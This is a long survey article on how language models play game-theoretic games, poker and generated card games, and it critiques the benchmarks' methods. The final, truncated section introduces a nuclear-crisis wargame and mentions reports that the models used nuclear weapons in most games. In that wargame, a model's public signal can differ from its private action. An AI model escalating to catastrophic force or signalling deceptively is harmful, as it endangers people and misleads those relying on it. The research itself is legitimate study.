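Economists have also spent decades studying how people play such games, so testers can compare models with humans as well as with optimal play. For example, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) gave people and models the same payoffs in an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to check.

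The drawback is that many of these games are famous, so a model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Many textbooks explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the payoffs from an earlier human experiment but calls the choices "blue" and "yellow" and never names the game. A strong model could probably still recognize it from the pattern of payoffs.

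### How GPT-4 played

The best-known study is *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It tested GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which were already old when it was published. None was a reasoning model, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models played.

The models played each other in 1,224 ten-round games from six families, all with two choices per player. GPT-4 did best overall. It did very well when both players wanted the same outcome and worse when they had to compromise.

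In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and the cooperator got nothing. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later one.

Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but GPT-4 scored 90 points this way and would have scored 72 by forgiving the opponent. Still, it wasn't simply maximizing its own score. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated too and scored 80 points when it could have scored 100. It also didn't change its play in the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect.

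GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes is harder to defend. In this game, two partners each choose between football and ballet. A partner earns 10 points for meeting at their own favorite, 7 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if the two go to different places. People often take turns, so the researchers wrote an opponent that alternated. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite and met the opponent only half the time, which is worth 50 points over ten rounds, compared with 85 for following the alternation.

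When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't use the pattern when choosing its own moves. When they had it predict first and then choose, it began taking turns. In a trial with 195 people, participants scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes against GPT-4 prompted this way than against the ordinary version. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma showed no detectable difference.

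Reasoning models may take this extra step without a special prompt, so this failure may no longer be common. Differences in how willing models are to cooperate seem to have lasted longer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several developers and generations, and its title gives the main finding. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with over 30,000 decisions, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also played in clearly different ways.

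### Noisy choices

Some games have no single best choice even in equilibrium. In the one below, each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match, especially on Heads, and Column wants to mismatch. Suppose Column plays Heads with probability q. Row earns 9q on average from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, which are equal when q is 1/10. If Row plays Heads with probability p, Column earns 1 − p on average from Heads and p from Tails, which are equal when p is 1/2. So in equilibrium Row plays Heads half the time and Column plays Heads a tenth of the time.

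Oddly, Row's large prize affects only what Column does. If the prize were 99 instead of 9, Row would still play Heads half the time, and Column would play Heads one time in a hundred. A beginner playing Row would probably lean toward Heads because of the large prize.

Economists often describe such players with a quantal response formula, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always:

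P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, u(a) is the average payoff the player expects from it, and the sum covers all available actions. The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly the player responds to differences in payoff. When λ is zero, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best response.

Suppose Row thinks Column plays Heads half the time. Row's expected payoff is then 4.5 from Heads and 0.5 from Tails. If λ is 1, Row plays Heads with probability exp(4.5) / (exp(4.5) + exp(0.5)), or about 98%. If λ is 0.25, the probability is about 73%.

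Column may notice this and play Tails more often. If both players have a λ of 1 and each correctly anticipates how often the other plays Heads, Row plays Heads about 89% of the time and Column about 31%. These rates are a quantal response equilibrium. They are far from 50% and 10%, although both players are responding sensibly to their payoffs.

The size of λ depends on the payoff units and the model's temperature setting, so λ isn't a reliable rationality score. A player with a λ of 1 when the payoffs are in dollars has a λ of 0.01 when the same payoffs are in cents. For these reasons, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, don't compare λ across games with different payoff scales or with estimates for humans.

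### What a depth score measures

A related approach estimates how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player responds to players at lower levels, and so on. *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a 2025 conference paper by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, combines this idea with quantal response. They had 22 models play each of 13 matrix games 30 times, then estimated the average reasoning depth that best explained each model's choices in each game.

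The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led most often. But a model's score could vary widely between games, as the baseline versions of three games show.

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, o1's score of 0.14 may just mean that it often cooperated. Defecting is the best response at level 1 and every level above it, so the formula can account for cooperation only as noise. A model that cooperates half the time or more will therefore look like one that chooses at random, however carefully it reasoned. This explanation seems more likely than o1 thinking almost five steps ahead in one game and hardly at all in this one.

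High scores can mislead too. In a game where players don't know which of two payoff tables applies, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 all scored 4.225. In both tables, one option gives the first player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so finding it takes only one step of reasoning. The identical scores probably mean that each model picked that option in all 30 trials.

Jia and colleagues also found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. For some models, the estimated depth changed when the prompt gave them a demographic identity, although the payoffs stayed the same.

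### When the testers get the optimum wrong

Pechon-Elkins and Chun analyzed 1,855 games among seven models, then had to withdraw some of their results. Their corrected paper is a useful warning that such tests easily go wrong.

One of their games is about bluffing. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but the opponent can challenge it. The challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation, so a challenge breaks even when a third of such claims are bluffs.

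The first version of the paper gave the equilibrium rate of bluffing as 34%, but that figure came from a simplified game with different payoffs from the one the models played. In the equilibrium that the researchers calculated for the real game, players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two-thirds of the time, and a third of all claims are bluffs. A model that bluffed 34% of the time overall would therefore be close to the equilibrium rate, but one that bluffed on only 34% of its low numbers would be bluffing about half as often as the equilibrium requires.

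A limit on the length of replies also caused some models to return empty answers, which the test software silently replaced with fixed moves. The data on strategic behavior therefore include some moves that the models didn't choose.

In the corrected data, the language models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. When the researchers predicted held-out choices, assuming that each language model bluffs at its own usual rate worked at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. Rewording the game's description raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

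### Beliefs and choices

A poor choice can come from a wrong belief about the opponent or from a failure to act on a correct one. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tried to separate these causes by telling models how many steps ahead their opponent was thinking, then asking them to find the best response. They tested eight models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

Most models managed this even against opponents that reasoned several levels deep, and reasoning models did clearly better than the others. In the game of guessing a fraction of the average, many of the mistakes were in arithmetic, which a calculator would fix.

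The researchers then let the models form their own beliefs in the guessing game. Against human opponents, the models typically stopped after two to four steps of reasoning, although many could go much further. Against copies of themselves, all eight typically reasoned to the equilibrium of zero. Stopping early against people seems like good judgment, since zero usually loses against ordinary people.

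Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also wrote a new game, with six unlabeled options per player, to rule out memorization. The models succeeded, which is good evidence that they can follow a chain of best responses in an unfamiliar table. But both players earn the same amount in every cell, so their interests never conflict, and the problem is easier than working out what a rival will do.

The models had more trouble randomizing. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20.

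In equilibrium, players ask for 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests earns 20 on average. For example, asking for 19 earns 19 plus a 5% chance of the extra 20.

Several models chose numbers in the right range but kept returning to one or a few of them. Raising the temperature barely helped. In a single game against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, this repetition doesn't lower a model's expected payoff, because all six numbers do equally well. But if an opponent learns that a model always chooses 17, he can choose 16 every time and collect 36.

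Smaller open models may have more basic problems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined three of them and described "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions." GPT-4 had a similar problem in the Battle of the Sexes, where it predicted the opponent's move but did not act on the prediction.

### Familiar games with new payoffs

Changing a famous game's payoffs is a good way to tell whether a model is calculating its strategy or recalling it from memory. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors. It tests several versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large against copies of themselves and against simple programs.

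In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win or loss between Rock and Paper counted triple. In equilibrium, players choose Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each, although most people would expect the change to make Paper more attractive. A model that reproduces the textbook answer of one-third each would lose an average of two-thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays Paper, or 16 points over a 24-round match.

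The researchers also swapped the labels, so that Scissors beats Rock, and combined both kinds of change. They conclude that the altered games showed limits in how well the models respond to incentives and apply their reasoning to a new structure.

Their results for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 cooperated with their copies in all 16 rounds and earned 64 points each. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 31 and 49 points. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning may hinder a mutually beneficial outcome.

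But two players who always defect earn 32 points each, and always defecting is the equilibrium when both know which round is the last. Akata and colleagues had counted GPT-4's readiness to defect as a reason it did well in this kind of game. Researchers can therefore judge the same behavior to be good or bad play, depending on whether they score individual or joint success.

A better test would make the textbook answer earn less than the alternative. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, but here the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a model that accepts 30 is probably giving the textbook answer for the standard game. The test works only if the proposer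 offers less than 40, and the same model plays both roles in this study, so the responder may never see such an offer.

*Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports that even early models handled new payoffs in 35 small games when the prompt included worked examples of how to search through the options and value each outcome. The models became less reliable when the researchers removed parts of that procedure.

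### Where the calculation breaks down

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on randomly generated payoff tables instead of famous games. In every table, one player's gain was the other's loss. The model had to give the probability with which each player should choose each option.

An answer's score was its exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's proposed strategy. An answer passed if this was less than a fifth of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted.

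| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games | 7×7 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Always choosing the option with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |

The same model had scored perfectly on textbook games, but it did much worse on random games than a simple rule that never randomizes. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success rate on the smallest of these games from 34% to 10%.

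Training helped a great deal, even on tables larger than any in the training set, but the trained model solved only about 1% of full 12×12 games. Table size doesn't fully explain this, because the model succeeded 95% of the time when the researchers expanded a 3×3 game to 12×12 by adding options that no sensible player would choose. It had apparently learned to discard bad options but couldn't handle many good ones at once.

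Nie and colleagues conclude that the model succeeds on named games by recalling answers rather than computing them. That may be true of this model, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a name. The random tables also had different payoffs and often a different structure, and some required players to randomize their moves. Giving the model the Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual payoffs but no name would have been a more direct test.

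The model is also small (9 billion parameters), and it had to reply in a fixed format, which left it little room to work through the problem. The researchers describe the study as deliberately narrow. The larger reasoning models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested did well on an unfamiliar 6×6 table, but their task was to find best responses in a game without conflict.

The weakness shown in the table matters less in practice because ordinary software can solve all of these games exactly with linear programming, a standard mathematical method. A company that needs an equilibrium should have the model set up the problem and the software solve it, much as Kordjamshidi and colleagues did with tax rules.

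### Does repeated play lead to equilibrium?

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, when AI agents play each other many times, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium without any special training.

The argument is roughly that each agent starts with beliefs about its opponent's strategy and updates them after every round. It then picks one of the strategies it considers possible at random, giving likelier ones a higher chance, and plays a best response to it. Over time, the agent's predictions of what will actually happen become accurate, so its best response to the prediction is nearly a best response to the real opponent. If this is true of every player, their play is close to an equilibrium.

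The assumptions do a lot of work here:

- The game never has a definite last round, and the theorem does not say how long "eventually" takes.
- No agent starts out treating as impossible something that the opponents actually do. In the version where agents sample strategies, each agent works from a finite list that must include the opponent's real strategy.
- The theorem excludes some games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors. The game of Heads and Tails above is also one of these.

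The result also doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. If players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma care enough about the future, lasting cooperation and endless defection can both be equilibria. An equilibrium can be bad for outsiders, as when sellers settle into charging high prices.

Kang tested the idea with copies of Qwen3.5-27B in five games of at least 200 rounds. Play ended in some kind of equilibrium in four of the five games when the model chose moves directly, with its reasoning turned off, and in all five when it first predicted the opponent's move. But neither method ever reached the specific cooperative pattern described in the prompt. Kang's own method followed that pattern at least 99.5% of the time, but 73% to 79% when the agents had to learn their payoffs from experience.

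In that method, the model only picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and software then simulates the possible replies and chooses the best one. The prompt also includes an instruction to expect the opponent to cooperate in the intended way. The experiment is therefore good evidence for building this kind of program around a model, but much weaker evidence that a model would find and sustain cooperation unaided.

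These results are consistent with the failures in the other studies, since an agent might learn to play well over 200 rounds with the same opponent and still do badly in a three-round negotiation.

### Is departing from equilibrium a mistake?

When the opponent departs from equilibrium, a player who sticks to it can earn much less than one who doesn't. If Column plays Heads half the time in the game above, a Row player who follows the equilibrium by also playing Heads half the time earns an average of 2.5 a round. A Row player who always plays Heads earns 4.5, and the noisy player with a λ of 1 earns about 4.4. A test that rewarded closeness to equilibrium would therefore give its lowest score to the player who always plays Heads, even though that player earns the most.

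The usual defense of equilibrium play is that opponents learn. If Row always plays Heads, Column will eventually switch to Tails, and Row will earn nothing. But Row's equilibrium strategy isn't especially safe here, because it earns only 0.5 if Column always plays Tails. Playing Heads a tenth of the time would earn Row 0.9 whatever Column did.

The defense is much stronger when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The equilibrium strategy is then also the safe one, because no opponent can beat it on average. A player who departs from it may do better against a weak opponent, but a strong one can exploit the departure.

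A model can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without misunderstanding the payoffs. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so it is the better choice if the two choices are independent. But two copies of the same model may well choose alike. If they always do, either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating gives the higher payoff. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a sound reason to cooperate. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel), a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

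Measuring two kinds of loss would be more useful than measuring distance from equilibrium. The first is how much the model gave up by not playing a best response to the opponents it faced. The second is how much it would lose to an opponent who had studied how it plays. A company that uses a model to bargain once with a stranger should care mostly about the first, while one whose model faces the same rivals every day should care at least as much about the second.

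## Newly generated card games

Models are trained on a great deal of text about games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, so changing the payoffs doesn't make the game entirely new to them. A few classic games are also a small sample of strategic situations. For example, a company that wants to know how a model will bid in its auctions learns little from the model's record at Rock-Paper-Scissors.

For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents card games, so that models have to play games they have never seen. Models can't have memorized the solution to a new game, but they may still know general principles, such as when to bluff, and the researchers want to measure that knowledge.

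### How the program makes a game

Every game in the benchmark has two players, hidden cards and a fixed number of chips, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The program that generates the games starts from a number called a seed. It chooses a sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at cards, then sets the deck, hand sizes and scoring. Each component has a written description, and the program joins these descriptions into a rulebook.

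Software then plays each game with random moves and rejects it if, for example, deals take too long or one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. The researchers picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

Game 4643 uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards. The hand with the most points wins the pot. A king counts 13 but carries a 3-point penalty, so it is worth no more than a ten, and the queen is the best single card. A pair of jacks earns a 3-point bonus, which makes it worth 25, one more than a pair of queens.

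A player with certain hands can look at one of the opponent's cards before the betting. Alice gets a look if her cards are all of one suit, which happens in one deal out of seven. Bob gets a look if his cards are all of one suit or if he has two clubs, which happens in four out of seven. Because the seats are unequal, the models play each deal twice, swapping seats the second time.

In the first round of betting, players can bet as much as they like. If both have more than 3 chips left, there is a second round. Before it starts, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw a card. These draws empty the deck, so a player who can see four cards then knows that the opponent holds the other four. There was therefore no reason to risk a chip to look at one of them, but a player has to read ahead in the rules to notice this.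 The outcome can still change after the betting, because some hands trigger another simultaneous choice or an offer to swap random cards.

### What makes a game hard

In the first version of *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) described games along six axes: state space, temporal depth, information sensitivity, opponent modeling, risk and brittleness. The current version uses those six only to select the 50 games, and describes the games along five new ones:

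- **State space** is the number of different situations a player can face.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the comparison between two actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- **Opponent dependence** is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- **Information** is how much a player loses by planning without taking their own cards into account.
- **Precision** is the cost of choosing something close to the best action, such as a slightly larger bet.

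The researchers calculated all five axes by simulating play between simple programs, so the axes describe the games rather than the models. A model's "capability profile" is how its advantage over other models grows or shrinks along each axis.

Temporal contingency separates strong models from weak ones better than the other axes, but it isn't a pure measure of planning, because unseen cards also raise the score. In the paper's example, a game that consisted of guessing a hidden coin toss would get the highest possible score, although it requires no planning.

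### Who won

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine played in April and May 2026, and three joined in September. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

The difference between two models' ratings is the expected margin per deal, which is the chips one gains minus the chips the other gains. If one player wins 3 chips, the other loses 3 and the margin is 6, so a rating difference of 1 means the higher-rated model wins half a chip per deal on average.

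| Model | Rating, all 50 games | Rating, eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
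| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The order of the top four models could be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.7 times as wide on the hardest games, but those games also have higher stakes, and adjusting for stakes reduces the ratio to 1.35. Thirty-four of the 50 rulebooks had a missing or incorrect detail. When the researchers reran matches with corrected rules, no model's rank changed by more than one place.

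The researchers could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. The five frontier (most advanced) models broke even on average against equilibrium play, and the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose an action that did at least as well against the equilibrium as any alternative.

As in the 11–20 game, a model that breaks even against an equilibrium can still lose to an opponent who learns its patterns of play. When the researchers gave models the same prompt ten times in situations that call for randomizing, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer. An opponent who exploited this could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, but that figure is calculated as if the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else. Most of the unsolved games, including nearly all the hardest ones, are too large to solve on one machine,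 so this evidence of near-perfect play comes mainly from the benchmark's easier games.

### Do results carry over to other games?

The researchers predicted how ten models would do on ten new games from the same generator before the models played them. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. The researchers also built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. Correlations for these ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and reached 0.95 when all six were pooled.

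General ability doesn't fully explain this. Scores on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes, had a correlation of only 0.72 with the pooled results. The card-game ranking still predicted those results well after the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, although the margin of error is wide with ten models.

These correlations are most useful for telling strong models from weak ones. All five frontier models beat all five others on the board game and in the market, but the order among the frontier models differed from their order on the benchmark. GPT-5.4, second of the five on the benchmark, came last of the five in both games. Claude Fable 5.1, last of the five on the benchmark, won the board game. Luck may explain some of these differences, since each new game had only 30 or 36 seat-swapped pairs of matches. A company choosing between two leading models should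 still test them on something close to its own task.

A model's results can also differ sharply between games that look alike on the five axes. The researchers call this local jaggedness. In the first version of the paper, two of the top three models were noticeably more volatile than the third. In the current version, the frontier models from April have similar levels of jaggedness, and Llama's is by far the highest.

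### What a model believes and what it does

Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's entire strategy in the prompt. On a scale from the worst possible response (0) to the best (1), GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without this information and about 1 with it. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both times, so it apparently couldn't use the information to play better.

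*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* traces this kind of failure inside three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). In its simplest game, the opponent chooses between A and B with fixed probabilities. The model sees the payoffs and every past move, and must answer with a single letter.

The researchers measured the model's belief about the opponent in two ways. They asked the model for the opponent's probabilities, and they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates those probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it answers. They call the probe's estimate an internal belief. They used both methods for other hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a small poker game.

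The probe was more accurate than the model's own statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in a party game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. Internal beliefs also became less accurate when the task required combining several steps. With the larger models, the probe identified which of two types the opponent was with more than 75% accuracy when one set of probabilities distinguished them, but with less than 65% accuracy when the probabilities also depended on the color of the round. Over repeated play, the models reacted less and less to new evidence.

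The gap between belief and action was larger. In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that gives the right action a 99% probability still earns slightly less than one that always chooses it. The payoffs are better evidence. Llama got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible result, and acting on the probe's estimate would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

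It is less clear whether Llama held a belief and ignored it. The opponent's probabilities are roughly a tally of past moves, and a simple formula using only the visible game record predicted them nearly as well as the probe did. But the same gap appeared with the probabilities that the models themselves stated, and that result is harder to dismiss.

The researchers then tried to change what the models believed by shifting their internal numbers. In the simple game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In the poker game, the effect on gpt-oss was no better than chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. It did reduce a bias toward the letter A. Without the belief in the prompt, Llama often gave the best action a probability above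 90% when it was labeled A, and a much lower one when it was labeled B.

These models had to answer without reasoning in writing, so the results mostly describe their immediate answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned first, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason first, would have gained by acting on its own stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The gap between stated beliefs and actions seems to be closing first in the simplest games.

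### Poker, and how many hands are enough

Poker is the most popular public test of play with hidden information. In heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up cards, and can bet any amount up to all their chips.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against a poker program that approximates an equilibrium. The models had no calculators or other tools. Results are in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

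| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 ± 25.6 |

GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. The best models are far better, but they still lose heavily by professional standards, since strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Slumbot, the specialized program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to the same company's program in 2022. The best general models now do about as well against this opponent, but that doesn't show that they would beat Slumbot.

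Luck adds a lot of uncertainty to such tests, so Provost and colleagues used AIVAT, a method that subtracts the estimated effect of lucky cards and of the program's own random choices. AIVAT cuts the margin of error to about a third, a reduction that would otherwise require ten times as many hands. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6's margin of error would be about 26 big blinds instead of 8.6, and its lead over Grok 4 could easily be due to chance.

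The scores also don't reflect how predictable GPT-5.3's large raises were. Before the shared cards appeared, it made them only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The benchmark program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never took advantage of this pattern. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit.

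Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training built around the program, but their main finding fits the *GENSTRAT* results. Frontier models play small betting games about as well as an equilibrium strategy, but fall behind in games as large as Texas Hold'em.

Contests between models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models, and TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits its consistent play. According to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*, the event lasted 3,799 hands, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 came second and third. In the GTO Wizard test, however, Grok 4 did about as well as it would have by folding every hand. It may be better at a full table than against one opponent, but a few thousand hands are also too few to rule out luck. By comparison, the match between GTO Wizard's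 program and Slumbot lasted 150,000 hands. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, or roughly 12,000 each if they shared the seats evenly.

Google's Game Arena, a public platform on its data science site Kaggle, added heads-up poker in February 2026, along with Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves through conversation. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at Werewolf, but does not say how many hands the poker ranking would be based on. The platform held a knockout tournament for the top eight poker models, which is a poor guide to skill because one unlucky match can eliminate the best player. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a sounder method for the original chess contest, in which every pair of models plays more than a hundred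 matches and the exhibition doesn't count toward the ranking.

### Models that call a solver

A model can play much better poker if other software chooses its moves. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested older models without help in two simplified forms of poker. All lost to programs designed to find an equilibrium, though some losses were small and each match lasted only 100 games. GPT-4o proposed folding a king and a ten, a hand with about a 60% chance of winning. A small Qwen model reasoned correctly that it should fold but then raised.

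The researchers next trained a model on about 5,000 examples of expert moves with explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward good moves. Its explanations came to resemble an expert's, but it still couldn't play competitively. So they built ToolPoker, which trains a model to send the situation to a solver. One request returns the recommended move, the chance of winning and the hands the opponent might hold. The model then plays the move and explains it. Dai and colleagues report that ToolPoker played better than earlier methods and that its explanations followed game theory much more closely.

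As with Kang's program, these results don't show that the model could work out a strategy by itself. The approach also requires a solver for the game, and solvers rarely exist for real negotiations.

Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues tested a different skill in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*. They asked models to write poker programs, which then played each other. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most successful programs. Its success depended on programming as well as strategy, and it made no decisions during the hands.

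### When both sides can gain

Zero-sum games test several skills that a negotiator also needs, such as planning ahead, drawing conclusions from an opponent's moves and hiding a weak position. But no mistake in these games can hurt both players. Suppose the seller whose machine is worth 40 to her asks 70, and the buyer would pay at most 60. If they walk away, they lose the 20 that a sale would have created, and neither gains. A poker player never has to look for a deal that benefits both sides, and gains nothing by telling an opponent the truth about her cards.

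In the negotiation that Shadarevian and colleagues built, models that ranked higher at the card games earned more for themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.82. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal. The correlation with the total value the two sides created was only 0.54, which could be chance with ten models. From this first test, skill at the card games seems to be a better guide to how much a model will claim for itself than to whether both sides will come out ahead.

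## Simulated nuclear crises

Each side in a nuclear crisis wants to come out ahead, but a full nuclear war would leave both far worse off than almost any compromise. No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, so military planners have little direct evidence to draw on. They study such crises through wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders and respond to an unfolding scenario.

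In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The results do not quite support some news reports' conclusion that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

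### One turn of a crisis

The two countries are fictional but resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has the better nuclear arsenal, and Beta has the larger army. President Alpha is young, cautious and Harvard-educated, while Premier Beta is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures.

Every turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the crisis, how far it can trust its opponent, and how good its own judgment is. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and, privately, the action it will actually take, which can differ from the signal. Both players finish all three phases before either sees the other's choices.

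The menu contains 30 moves. Payne gives each one a number, which the models never see.

| Value | Moves |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear moves, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
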